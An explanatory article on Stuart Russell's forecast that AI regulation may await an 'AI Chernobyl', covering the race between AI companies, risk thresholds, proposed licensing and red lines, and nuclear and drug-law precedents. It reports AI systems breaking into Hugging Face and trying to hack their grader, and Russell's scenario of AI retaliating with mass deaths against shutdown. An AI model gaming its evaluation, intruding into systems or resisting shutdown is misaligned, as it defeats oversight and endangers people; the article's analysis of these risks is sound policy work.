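# Stuart Russell's forecast that AI regulation may wait for an "AI Chernobyl"

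## What Russell said, and when

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long advocated binding safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard university textbook. He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He has said repeatedly that governments may not regulate AI effectively until it causes a disaster on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Since September 2025 he has mostly attributed this view to the chief executive of a leading AI company, whom he does not name.

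The regulation Russell has in mind would require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. An "AI Chernobyl", or Chernobyl-scale disaster, is an AI-caused disaster large enough to change public policy.

The accident in Russell's comparison happened on 26 April 1986 at the Chernobyl power plant near Pripyat, in Soviet Ukraine. Operators lost control of a reactor during a safety test. It exploded, burned for days and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing in public until two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from several thousand to tens of thousands.

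### Early uses of the comparison

Russell was drawing the parallel with Chernobyl well before he had an executive to quote. His book *Human Compatible*, on how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves, came out in October 2019. In a Financial Times column from about that time, which the NZ Herald reprinted, John Thornhill wrote of Russell's fear that "it may take a Chernobyl-scale tragedy" before people see how much control matters. The phrasing is Thornhill's, but he attributes the fear to Russell. Thornhill reports only that such a tragedy may be needed to wake people up, and does not mention what legislatures would then do.

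In April 2023 Russell used the same image to argue for rules before a disaster happens. He had just signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *'A Chernobyl for AI' looms if artificial intelligence is kept unchecked*, D'Cruze (2023) reported his explanation of what the signatories wanted. Russell said that anyone who wants to build a nuclear power plant must first convince the government that it will survive an earthquake and will not explode as Chernobyl did. He wanted AI developers to meet the same requirement, because "we do not want a Chernobyl for AI." His explanation included no forecast of when governments would act, and he conceded that it was hard to say what an AI Chernobyl would look like.

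Russell seems to have rarely mentioned Chernobyl in public over the next two years, but he still demanded proof of safety in advance. In September 2023 he said, "We can't afford to take 30 or 40 years, we can't afford mistakes" (Fortune, 2023). In February 2025, days before a global AI summit in Paris, he called in an interview for "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm (AFP, *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, 2025). Someone who thinks society can't risk mistakes has a strong reason not to want it to learn from disaster, which makes the story he began to tell that autumn more striking.

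### The chief executive's remark

Russell's earliest known telling is in *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks*, an interview with the market researcher Daniel Faggella that The AI in Business Podcast released on 27 September 2025. They were discussing the founders of companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks. Russell said he had recently spoken to one founder whose "best-case scenario is that we have a Chernobyl-sized disaster", because governments were not taking the danger seriously and a disaster would make them do so. The quotation comes from a machine-generated summary of the podcast, so its exact wording is less certain than that of some later versions.

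Russell told the story again on the podcast For Humanity on 25 October, and to a much larger audience on 4 December in The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview with Steven Bartlett. In that version, the executive foresaw either a disaster comparable to Chernobyl that would force governments to regulate, or no regulation and a complete loss of human control over AI, which would be much worse.

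The most careful wording appeared the same month in The Times, in Damian Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. In it, Russell says the executive sees an arms race that no single company can leave and that only a government could stop, by "insisting on effective regulation". He says the executive does not expect any government to do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that the executive considers such a disaster "the best we can hope for".

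Russell repeated the story in New Delhi in February 2026. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he says that nearly all the leading chief executives have admitted an enormous risk to humanity and privately wish they could stop. One of them was so pessimistic that he called a Chernobyl-scale disaster "the best case", because it "would get governments to regulate". Russell wrote about the subject again in the Guardian on 17 June 2026.

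A month later, Russell gave the fullest account of the executive's reasoning on a podcast with Nils Gilman. *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, by Nathan Gardels in the magazine Noema, printed the passage shortly after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Russell said the executive expects no government to step in before a Chernobyl-scale disaster and regards such a disaster as the good outcome. The other possibility is that governments stay out and "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" follows.

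Russell is the only source for all these accounts, which may well go back to a single conversation. Outsiders cannot check what the executive said, how seriously he meant it or whether he still thinks so. Russell's retellings do not corroborate the story, though they have stayed consistent in substance for most of a year. In New Delhi he gave one small clue to the executive's identity. He named Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as the one person who had said publicly that he wished he could stop, and then attributed the Chernobyl remark to one of "the other CEOs". Taken literally, that rules out Amodei, but it is weak evidence for identifying anyone else.

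Public statements make the anecdote easier to believe. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, provided that everyone else stopped too. An executive who says that in public might plausibly say something more pessimistic in private. But wanting a collective halt doesn't imply believing that only mass casualties will produce one, and Russell's word is the only evidence that an executive believes that.

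### What kind of disaster

Russell described several possibilities to Whitworth. A coordinated trading attack on financial markets could set off a global recession, or cyberattacks could bring down the world's communication systems. AI could shift people's opinions until a war or civil conflict broke out. Somebody could engineer a small pandemic. He said people using AI as a tool might start any of these, and so might AI systems themselves, as a "retaliatory warning to humanity if we try to shut them down". He estimated thousands or millions of deaths, including indirect deaths from economic collapse, and a cost of between several hundred billion dollars and trillions.

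That range runs from roughly the estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll to the tolls of the worst wars and epidemics. Two people who accept the forecast could therefore disagree about whether a given event was "Chernobyl-scale".

The scenarios also differ from a reactor explosion in how easily people could identify the technology at fault. Once the news of Chernobyl was out, nobody could doubt that a nuclear reactor had failed. A recession that began with automated trading, or a civil war that began with manipulated opinion, would have many other possible causes, and companies and governments would argue over AI's share of the blame. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might not know for years whether AI had helped the people who made the pathogen. Russell's forecast depends on the public and its representatives blaming AI for a disaster, and in some of his own examples they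 might not, no matter how many people died.

### Why a disaster could be the "best case"

The phrase sounds monstrous out of context, and Russell has been careful with it ("Not that it would be pleasant," he told Whitworth). The executive is ranking the outcomes he considers realistic. In one, AI does terrible but limited damage, and governments respond with effective rules that prevent anything worse. In the other, nothing prompts governments to act, the companies keep racing because each fears being overtaken, and the first real catastrophe is one from which there may be no recovery, which Whitworth explains means the end of humanity.

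A third outcome, in which governments impose the rules before anyone dies, would be better than both. The executive leaves it off his list because he does not believe it will happen, so by "best" he means the better of the other two.

The ranking therefore assumes that governments won't regulate without a disaster and that they would regulate effectively after one. If they might regulate without a disaster, the best case is that they do, and the remark becomes an excuse for fatalism. If they would respond to a disaster with weak rules, or with rules aimed at the wrong danger, the world would suffer the smaller catastrophe and still be on course for the larger one. For example, after an engineered pandemic, governments might quickly pass a law against the misuse of AI by terrorists that does little about systems that escape their developers' control.

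In the conversation that Gardels reports, Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition", the stage at which an AI system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. A less visible threshold comes earlier, when the time left until loss of control becomes shorter than the time researchers need to work out how to keep control. Most of the people he talks to think the world has already passed it. If they are right, a disaster would help only by leading governments to slow or halt development, because safety research at its present pace would finish too late. In one of Russell's own scenarios, an AI system causes mass deaths in retaliation for an attempted shutdown. A system capable of that may already be beyond the reach of any regulator, so the disaster might come too late for regulation to help.

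### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Journalists, and sometimes Russell himself, have let several different propositions run together under the Chernobyl heading.

The most sweeping is that no regulation of any kind will come without a disaster. NDTV came close to this when it opened its report by saying that, according to Russell, only a disaster like Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety. Neither Russell's quoted remarks nor the executive's go that far, and Russell's other statements contradict the claim. He told Whitworth that developers in China must submit their systems to "rigorous testing by the government", a requirement China introduced without an AI Chernobyl.

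A narrower claim is that no *effective* regulation will come without a disaster. The executive holds this view, and Russell relays it in almost the same terms in The Times and in Noema. It is less clear whether Russell shares it. After reporting the executive's view to Whitworth, he added, "that's the only way we're going to get the regulation", which could be his own opinion or more of the paraphrase. Others have attributed the claim to him. The producers of The Diary Of A CEO advertised the episode as Russell's account of "why only a nuclear-level AI catastrophe will wake us up", and Gardels ended his article by hoping that "Russell is wrong that only a disaster can save us".

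Much of what Russell says and does suggests a weaker belief. In New Delhi he urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of harm, which he would have little reason to do if he were sure they would not listen. He encouraged Bartlett's audience to contact their political representatives. He told Whitworth that countries were coming to recognise that everyone loses if AI becomes uncontrollable, with the United States "to some extent" the exception. He also described a possible way to avoid the danger without a disaster or regulation. He saw a 75 per cent chance that the AI investment bubble would burst, and hoped this might give researchers a decade to redirect the technology. The fairest reading is that his own view is still roughly the one Thornhill reported in 2019, that it *may* take a disaster, and that it was the executive who said "only" a disaster would do.

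The remaining claim is that effective regulation will follow if a disaster happens. It is logically independent of the other two, since a disaster could be necessary for good rules and still fail to produce them. The executive has to believe something like this, or he could not call the disaster a best case. The versions of his remark differ on what the disaster would achieve. In the September 2025 version, it would make the government "take this seriously". In the New Delhi version, it "would get governments to regulate". In the Noema version, it is the only route to "effective intervention". Governments could take AI seriously without regulating it, or regulate it ineffectively. Russell has not clearly asserted in his own voice that a disaster would lead to effective regulation.

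### Hinton's version

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, also used the Chernobyl comparison, telling the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reports that he meant an AI-powered attack that causes a massive brownout, or takes down power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period. Hinton thought that people could recover from it and that it "may be enough to make people really pay attention", where by "people" he meant "world leaders other than Trump".

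In a Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), Hinton also puts the Hugging Face break-in at the level of Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. He saw the break-in as a dangerous warning short of the real disaster. In the Chinese account, hackers would cause that disaster by using AI against critical infrastructure, while Landymore allows for AI systems acting alone. Later that month Hinton spoke to Channel 4 News. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, quotes him as seeing "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity, though he thought people could still do a lot to prevent it.

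Hinton predicts the disaster itself and gives a date. Russell and his executive give no date and discuss what governments will do in the meantime. Hinton does not say that governments must wait for a disaster. According to 凤凰网, he wants mandatory safety tests and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, along with common international standards. Either forecast could be right without the other. A week-long blackout in 2027 would prove Hinton right even if governments had already passed strict rules. If 2027 ended with no blackout and no effective regulation, Hinton would have been wrong, but the executive could still be right.

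## Why Russell thinks companies will not stop by themselves

The executive's remark makes sense only if the companies cannot end the race on their own. Russell points out that the people running them admit they may be building something that kills everyone. But any one of them who stopped would fall behind the others or lose his job. Someone outside the race therefore has to end it, and he thinks only governments have the power to do so.

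Russell relies on the executives' own words to show that they admit the risk. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and others signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Whitworth lists later estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 25 per cent from Amodei, 20 per cent from Elon Musk of xAI and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai.

In Gardels' article, Russell says that a chief executive who held back the next system until researchers could control it would put his company out of business, and that the investors would fire him. In October 2025, Russell and about 800 others signed a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Altman and Amodei did not sign, and Russell blamed their investors.

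Russell probably overstates the danger that investors would dismiss an executive for stopping. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but gave it only to selected organisations, saying that it was too good at finding flaws in software. Investors tolerated this, and by June a funding round had valued the company at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American. But Anthropic had held back only a release, not its research, and it soon sold a constrained version called Fable. Musk, who owns xAI, has less to fear from investors than a hired executive does, though they all face the threat of being overtaken by competitors.

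### The race as a game

Gardels describes the chief executives' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off when everyone does. Suppose companies A and B can each race or stop. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B stops | B races |
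|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B stops, company A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 point when both could have had 3 by stopping. Promises don't help, because each company gains by breaking its own. A government could help by penalizing racing, since any penalty above 1 point makes stopping the better choice whatever the other company does.

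These payoffs leave out the risk of extinction, which is the reason for wanting to stop. Suppose that racing, by one company or both, carries a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that each company scores that outcome as −4. A company racing alone then has a 75 per cent chance of 4 and a 25 per cent chance of −4, so its expected payoff is 2. The same calculation for the other cells gives a different game.

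| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | −0.25, −0.25 |

A still does better to race if B races. But if B stops, A now prefers to stop too, because stopping gets it 3 instead of 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Once each company can see that the other has stopped, neither gains by starting again. But mutual racing is also stable, so two companies that would both rather stop can keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

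With these payoffs, A should stop if it thinks B is more than about 43 per cent likely to stop. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. Suppose A has four, any one of which could spoil the arrangement by racing. If A gives each an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 41 per cent, so A races.

Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how seriously their leaders take their own estimates of the risk. If extinction is scored at −4, the dilemma ends when the risk reaches 12.5 per cent, so someone who believed Pichai's 10 per cent would still race against a rival that had stopped. But −4 is far too mild a score for the death of everyone. At −100, a risk of 1 per cent is enough to end the dilemma. If the executives are as frightened as Russell says, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, unless each thinks that his own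 system would be the safe one.

### What the executives say about stopping

Russell says Amodei and Hassabis would stop if everyone else did, which fits an assurance game. Their own statements are more guarded. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to Robert Wright's newsletter, excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

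Hassabis and Amodei also shared a panel there, according to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. The moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". So he sees something like an assurance game between the two companies and something closer to a prisoner's dilemma between countries.

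In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also called the incentive to cheat "enormous", because whoever carried on in secret could inherit the lead. Verification matters because rivals who catch a cheater early will start racing again, so the cheater loses the advantage of racing alone. Anthropic conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

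Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk both said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, though agreeing with the essay does not commit them to act on it.

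Russell's claim that Amodei wants to stop is too strong. Amodei was asking for a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Stops" in the tables is better read as "slows down".

If AI companies are in an assurance game, where each would stop if it trusted the others to stop, governments have less to do than the unnamed executive supposes. They could achieve a lot by making an agreement between the companies legal and verifiable. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, which legislators could provide before a disaster. In a prisoner's dilemma, governments would have to compel companies that would rather race, and the executive thinks only a disaster will give governments the will to do that. Russell seems open to either approach,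 because in Gardels' account he wants government to help the chief executives reach an agreement or else impose control. Both approaches are harder to apply to China, since no American law binds its developers and Amodei doubts that an agreement with them could be enforced.

There are reasons to doubt what the executives say they want. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic offered to pause days after filing confidentially to go public. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

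Companies that ask for rules have also fought them. Russell said on a World Economic Forum podcast that Altman had essentially agreed with the 2023 pause letter that governments should enforce strict safety criteria. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. According to an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), powerful technology companies have lobbied against having to submit their models for testing before release. A company that preferred mutual restraint should usually welcome a law binding its competitors, so the lobbying is some evidence that the prisoner's dilemma is the better model. However, such a company might still fairly oppose a bill that is badly drafted or spares its foreign rivals.

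### How much risk is acceptable

Russell also argues that the risk far exceeds what any regulator would allow. He told Whitworth that if a one in 10 million chance a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Russell's multiples don't fit the estimates that Whitworth lists. Amodei's 25 per cent is 25 million times the looser limit of one in 100 million, and 250 million times the stricter limit of one in a billion. Russell's multiples of 100,000 and a million imply a risk of 0.1 per cent, 250 times lower than Amodei's figure. He may have chosen a cautious number or made a mistake.

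He also mixes yearly and total risk. The limit for a meltdown is per year, and presumably so is the limit for extinction. The executives' estimates are totals with no stated period. At a constant rate over ten years, a total of 25 per cent is about 2.8 per cent a year, or 2.8 million to 28 million times the extinction limit. The same total would have to be spread over nearly three centuries to give 0.1 per cent a year. Whitworth also describes the estimates as the chance of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could include disasters that leave survivors.

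The more basic objection is that the estimates are opinions. Engineers can calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on human extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, five times Pichai's figure, and presents this as his belief. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it.

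The ratio is therefore not a measurement, but Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on its being exact. Even if Amodei's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 25,000 times the looser limit. Russell can also argue that developers should have to show that the risk is below the limit, and that at present they can't. This argument works only if the danger is plausible, because otherwise anyone could block any technology by imagining a catastrophe. The developers' own warnings make the danger more plausible, but they are weaker evidence because sceptics suspect developers of exaggerating to advertise their products.

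### The rules he wants

Russell proposes requiring proof of safety before AI systems are released, rather than waiting for a disaster. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, made this case to a US Senate forum, citing the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. His proposal amounts to licensing, in which a public authority must approve a product before anyone may sell it. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement, and in January 2026 he was still telling Handelsblatt that it was hard to define for AI (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026).

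Russell therefore asked, as a minimum, for proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. Any system that did one of these things would have to come off the market at once. Every copy of an openly published model would have to register itself and carry code that let a regulator shut it down. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he also proposed fining the developer 10 per cent of its annual revenue, at the CogX festival in London in September 2023. A penalty of that sort would make stopping the better choice in the first table.

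In his Senate statement, Russell calls the internal workings of these models "largely impossible to understand". Nobody can prove that such a system will never defame anyone, so a regulator that applied the standard strictly would have to keep today's chatbots off the market until developers found another way to build them. Russell sees the research that this would force on companies as a benefit.

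A rule that applies at release would also miss earlier accidents, such as a model escaping during testing. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents crossed the line against breaking into other computers and, by Amodei's account, also tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly close this gap because they would inspect training as well as finished models.

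Russell told Whitworth that his best bet for preventing unsafe systems was chips that check whether software is safe to run. Anyone can copy software for nothing and publish it anonymously, but advanced chips come from a few enormously expensive factories. The chip would not run a program without a valid proof of compliance, so it could also stop leaked and illegal copies. Russell admits that it will be hard to build. Someone would also have to work out how to write the proof, which is also the difficulty with red lines.

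Other speakers at CogX worried about the drawbacks of regulation. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's intelligence service MI6, said that laws are often out of date by the time they pass, and that stifling innovation could leave Britain dependent on China. Red lines are less likely to become outdated, because they forbid behaviour rather than particular techniques. Roeland Decorte, who runs a start-up, feared that governments would listen to large companies and academics and ignore founders. Licensing could put founders at a further disadvantage, since large companies can more easily afford to prepare a long safety case. Regulating only the most capable systems would exempt most start-ups, but not those trying to compete with the leading AI companies.

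Delay would also mean more deaths if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He still favours slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the premise of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think people can keep control through familiar means such as audits and monitoring, and they warn that confining AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power. If they are right, companies that race are just competing, and governments have no dilemma to solve. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, likewise calls Fable "just another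 incremental improvement".

Their case is stronger on adoption than on control. Anthropic itself expects clinical trials, elections and other slow human processes to set the pace of change for most people. But some harms don't depend on wide adoption. According to Anthropic, an early version of Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, faster than people could patch them. An attacker with a similar model could exploit such flaws immediately, even if everyone else adopted AI slowly.

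## Whether disasters bring regulation: nuclear power and other precedents

The unnamed executive expects governments to regulate AI effectively only after a disaster. The history of nuclear power fits that pattern poorly. The United States had a licensing law for reactors decades before Chernobyl, and the accident changed the rules less than the phrase "AI Chernobyl" suggests.

### Nuclear power

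A 1946 law gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened it to private companies but required them to obtain licences. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), a company had to submit a safety analysis to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to get a construction permit, and needed a second licence to load fuel and start the finished reactor. The commission's staff and a panel of outside experts both reviewed each application. Congress enacted this licensing requirement 32 years before Chernobyl, and Russell is asking for much the same thing for AI.

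Congress did so despite two difficulties that opponents of AI licensing also raise. Officials believed they were in a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Engineers also lacked basic knowledge, such as how radiation would affect reactor materials, so the AEC could not write universal standards. It judged each design separately and asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety.

In other respects Congress had an easier task in 1954. Licensing gave companies a new freedom, whereas it would take one away from AI developers. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone what nuclear fission could do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which contrast the consensus after Hiroshima with today's disagreement about AI. A defender of the executive could therefore say that nuclear regulation did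 follow a disaster, just not a reactor accident. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, objects that governments understood the bomb's potential before anyone had detonated one. That is true, but those governments responded to this understanding by building the bomb.

The early regulation had a serious flaw, because the AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as police it. One of its commissioners feared in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The following year the AEC let a consortium start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite its outside experts' reservations. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, without harming anyone. In 1974, after years of public argument and without a disaster, Congress abolished the AEC and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By then, according to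 the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it.

About half of one reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, though little radiation escaped. The accident led the NRC, still a new agency, to pay much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and the way small equipment failures can grow into severe accidents. The power companies also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. In October 2026, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommended the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI companies, which he thinks can similarly be harmed by one another's mistakes. But the nuclear companies also answered to a regulator that could shut their plants.

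Chernobyl's main effects on the rules were international. In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries deal with such accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It obliges its members to license reactors, which most already did, and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits the accident with safety improvements to the remaining reactors of the same type, and with the founding of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members share good practice and assess one another.

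Chernobyl brought quicker warnings, closer cooperation and safer Soviet-designed reactors, but it did not create licensing. The executive is hoping an AI disaster would do more, since most countries have no AI equivalent of the NRC to strengthen. Repairs would also be harder. Engineers could modify every reactor of the Chernobyl type, seven of which are still running, all in Russia, but nobody could recall every copy of a released AI model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model spreads cheaply once its developer has released it.

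### Did Chernobyl destroy the industry?

D'Cruze wrote in 2023 that Chernobyl "destroyed the nuclear industry". If that were true, AI companies would have a strong commercial reason to want rules before an AI disaster.

Reactor construction was already declining before the accident at Three Mile Island, which made the slump worse. Builders started work on more than 40 reactors worldwide in 1976, the peak year, and on roughly half as many a year by the early 1980s. In the United States, utilities eventually cancelled nearly every reactor they had ordered after 1973, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising sharply. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and their government closed the country's plants. Worldwide, builders started only a handful of reactors a year in the 1990s.

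Existing nuclear plants kept running after Chernobyl, and the world's nuclear output grew by more than half in the next 20 years. Porritt, a critic of the industry, writes in *Chernobyl + 40* that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 16 per cent in 1986 to 11 per cent in 2015 and 9 per cent now. Porritt blames the Fukushima accident of 2011 for this decline at least as much as Chernobyl. Although the nuclear industry was already in trouble before Chernobyl, the damage the accident did is still a warning to AI companies, because most of the firms that suffered had nothing to do with it.

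### Medicines

Russell also lists medicines as a precedent, and the history of American drug law supports the executive's view much better than the history of nuclear reactors does.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

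This is the sequence the executive predicts, with effective regulation arriving within a year of a disaster, but the disaster was far smaller than the ones Russell describes. Reformers had also been trying to get a new drug law through Congress since 1933, so legislators already had a bill when the deaths made it hard to oppose.

Thalidomide also led to stricter regulation. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe malformations in around 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the US market. The news nonetheless revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had begun by investigating drug prices. The amendments Congress passed in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could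 start selling if the agency did not object in time.

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it. Yet Congress responded to the tragedy partly with that requirement, which Kefauver had wanted for other reasons. An AI disaster might likewise lead legislators to pass whichever bill was furthest along, whether or not it addressed the cause. The case also suggests that a disaster in one country can prompt regulation in another.

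### Rules without a disaster, and a disaster without rules

Two cases from outside Russell's list test the forecast from opposite directions.

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to its risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, issued guidelines, although nobody had been hurt.

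However, the guidelines were not law and bound only institutions that took the agency's money. Congress considered bills to cover private companies but passed none. The scientists were also few, mostly publicly funded and not yet competing commercially. AI developers differ from them in all these respects, so Asilomar is weak evidence that AI companies would accept restraint, though it does show that people can take precautions before anyone is harmed.

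The Equifax breach of 2017, by contrast, did not lead Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law. Hackers stole Social Security numbers and other personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit-reporting company, which was plainly at fault and agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. Congress did make it free for people to freeze their credit files. But bills to create a comprehensive privacy law died in 2022 and 2024, partly because legislators disagreed about whether it should override state laws and whether individuals could sue, and none appears to have passed since. The breach killed nobody, so an AI disaster with thousands of deaths would put far more pressure on Congress, but the same disagreements could block AI law as well.

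### What makes a disaster change policy

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly and, in *After Disaster*, compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, sets out the theory. Kingdon thought policy was most likely to change when people recognised a problem, a solution was ready and the political mood was favourable. A disaster can make people recognise the problem and may change the mood, but someone must already have drafted a solution.

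Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much effect one will have. The blogger Gwern criticizes the idea of "warning shots", AI incidents that reveal a danger without causing irreversible harm. He argues that in practice people mean an event that will convince them, which makes the definition circular. The Chernobyl forecast has the same weakness, because it is true by definition if a disaster counts as an AI Chernobyl only when it changes policy. To test the forecast, somebody would first have to set a threshold in deaths or dollars.

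Disasters are more likely to bring regulation when their victims are visible. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did no physical damage, but it caused queues at petrol stations and the White House got involved. A long blackout would therefore be a stronger focusing event than a slow manipulation of public opinion.

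For a disaster to bring regulation, people must also agree on its cause, and this is the condition an AI disaster is most likely to fail. Investigators still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. According to the LessWrong post, a company's chat records might reveal that AI had helped create an engineered pandemic, but only if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over; a careful attacker could also split the work between several accounts or use a model that keeps no records. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, since agents can write code at a speed that reveals their involvement.

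Even if investigators were certain that an AI system had caused a disaster, they might not know what to fix. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable fault in the wiring and redesigned the spacecraft. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies cannot do the same, because they do not understand their models well enough to find the faulty part. Instead, they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. A regulator could still order them to stop, but it would struggle to write the kind of detailed safety rule that follows an air crash.

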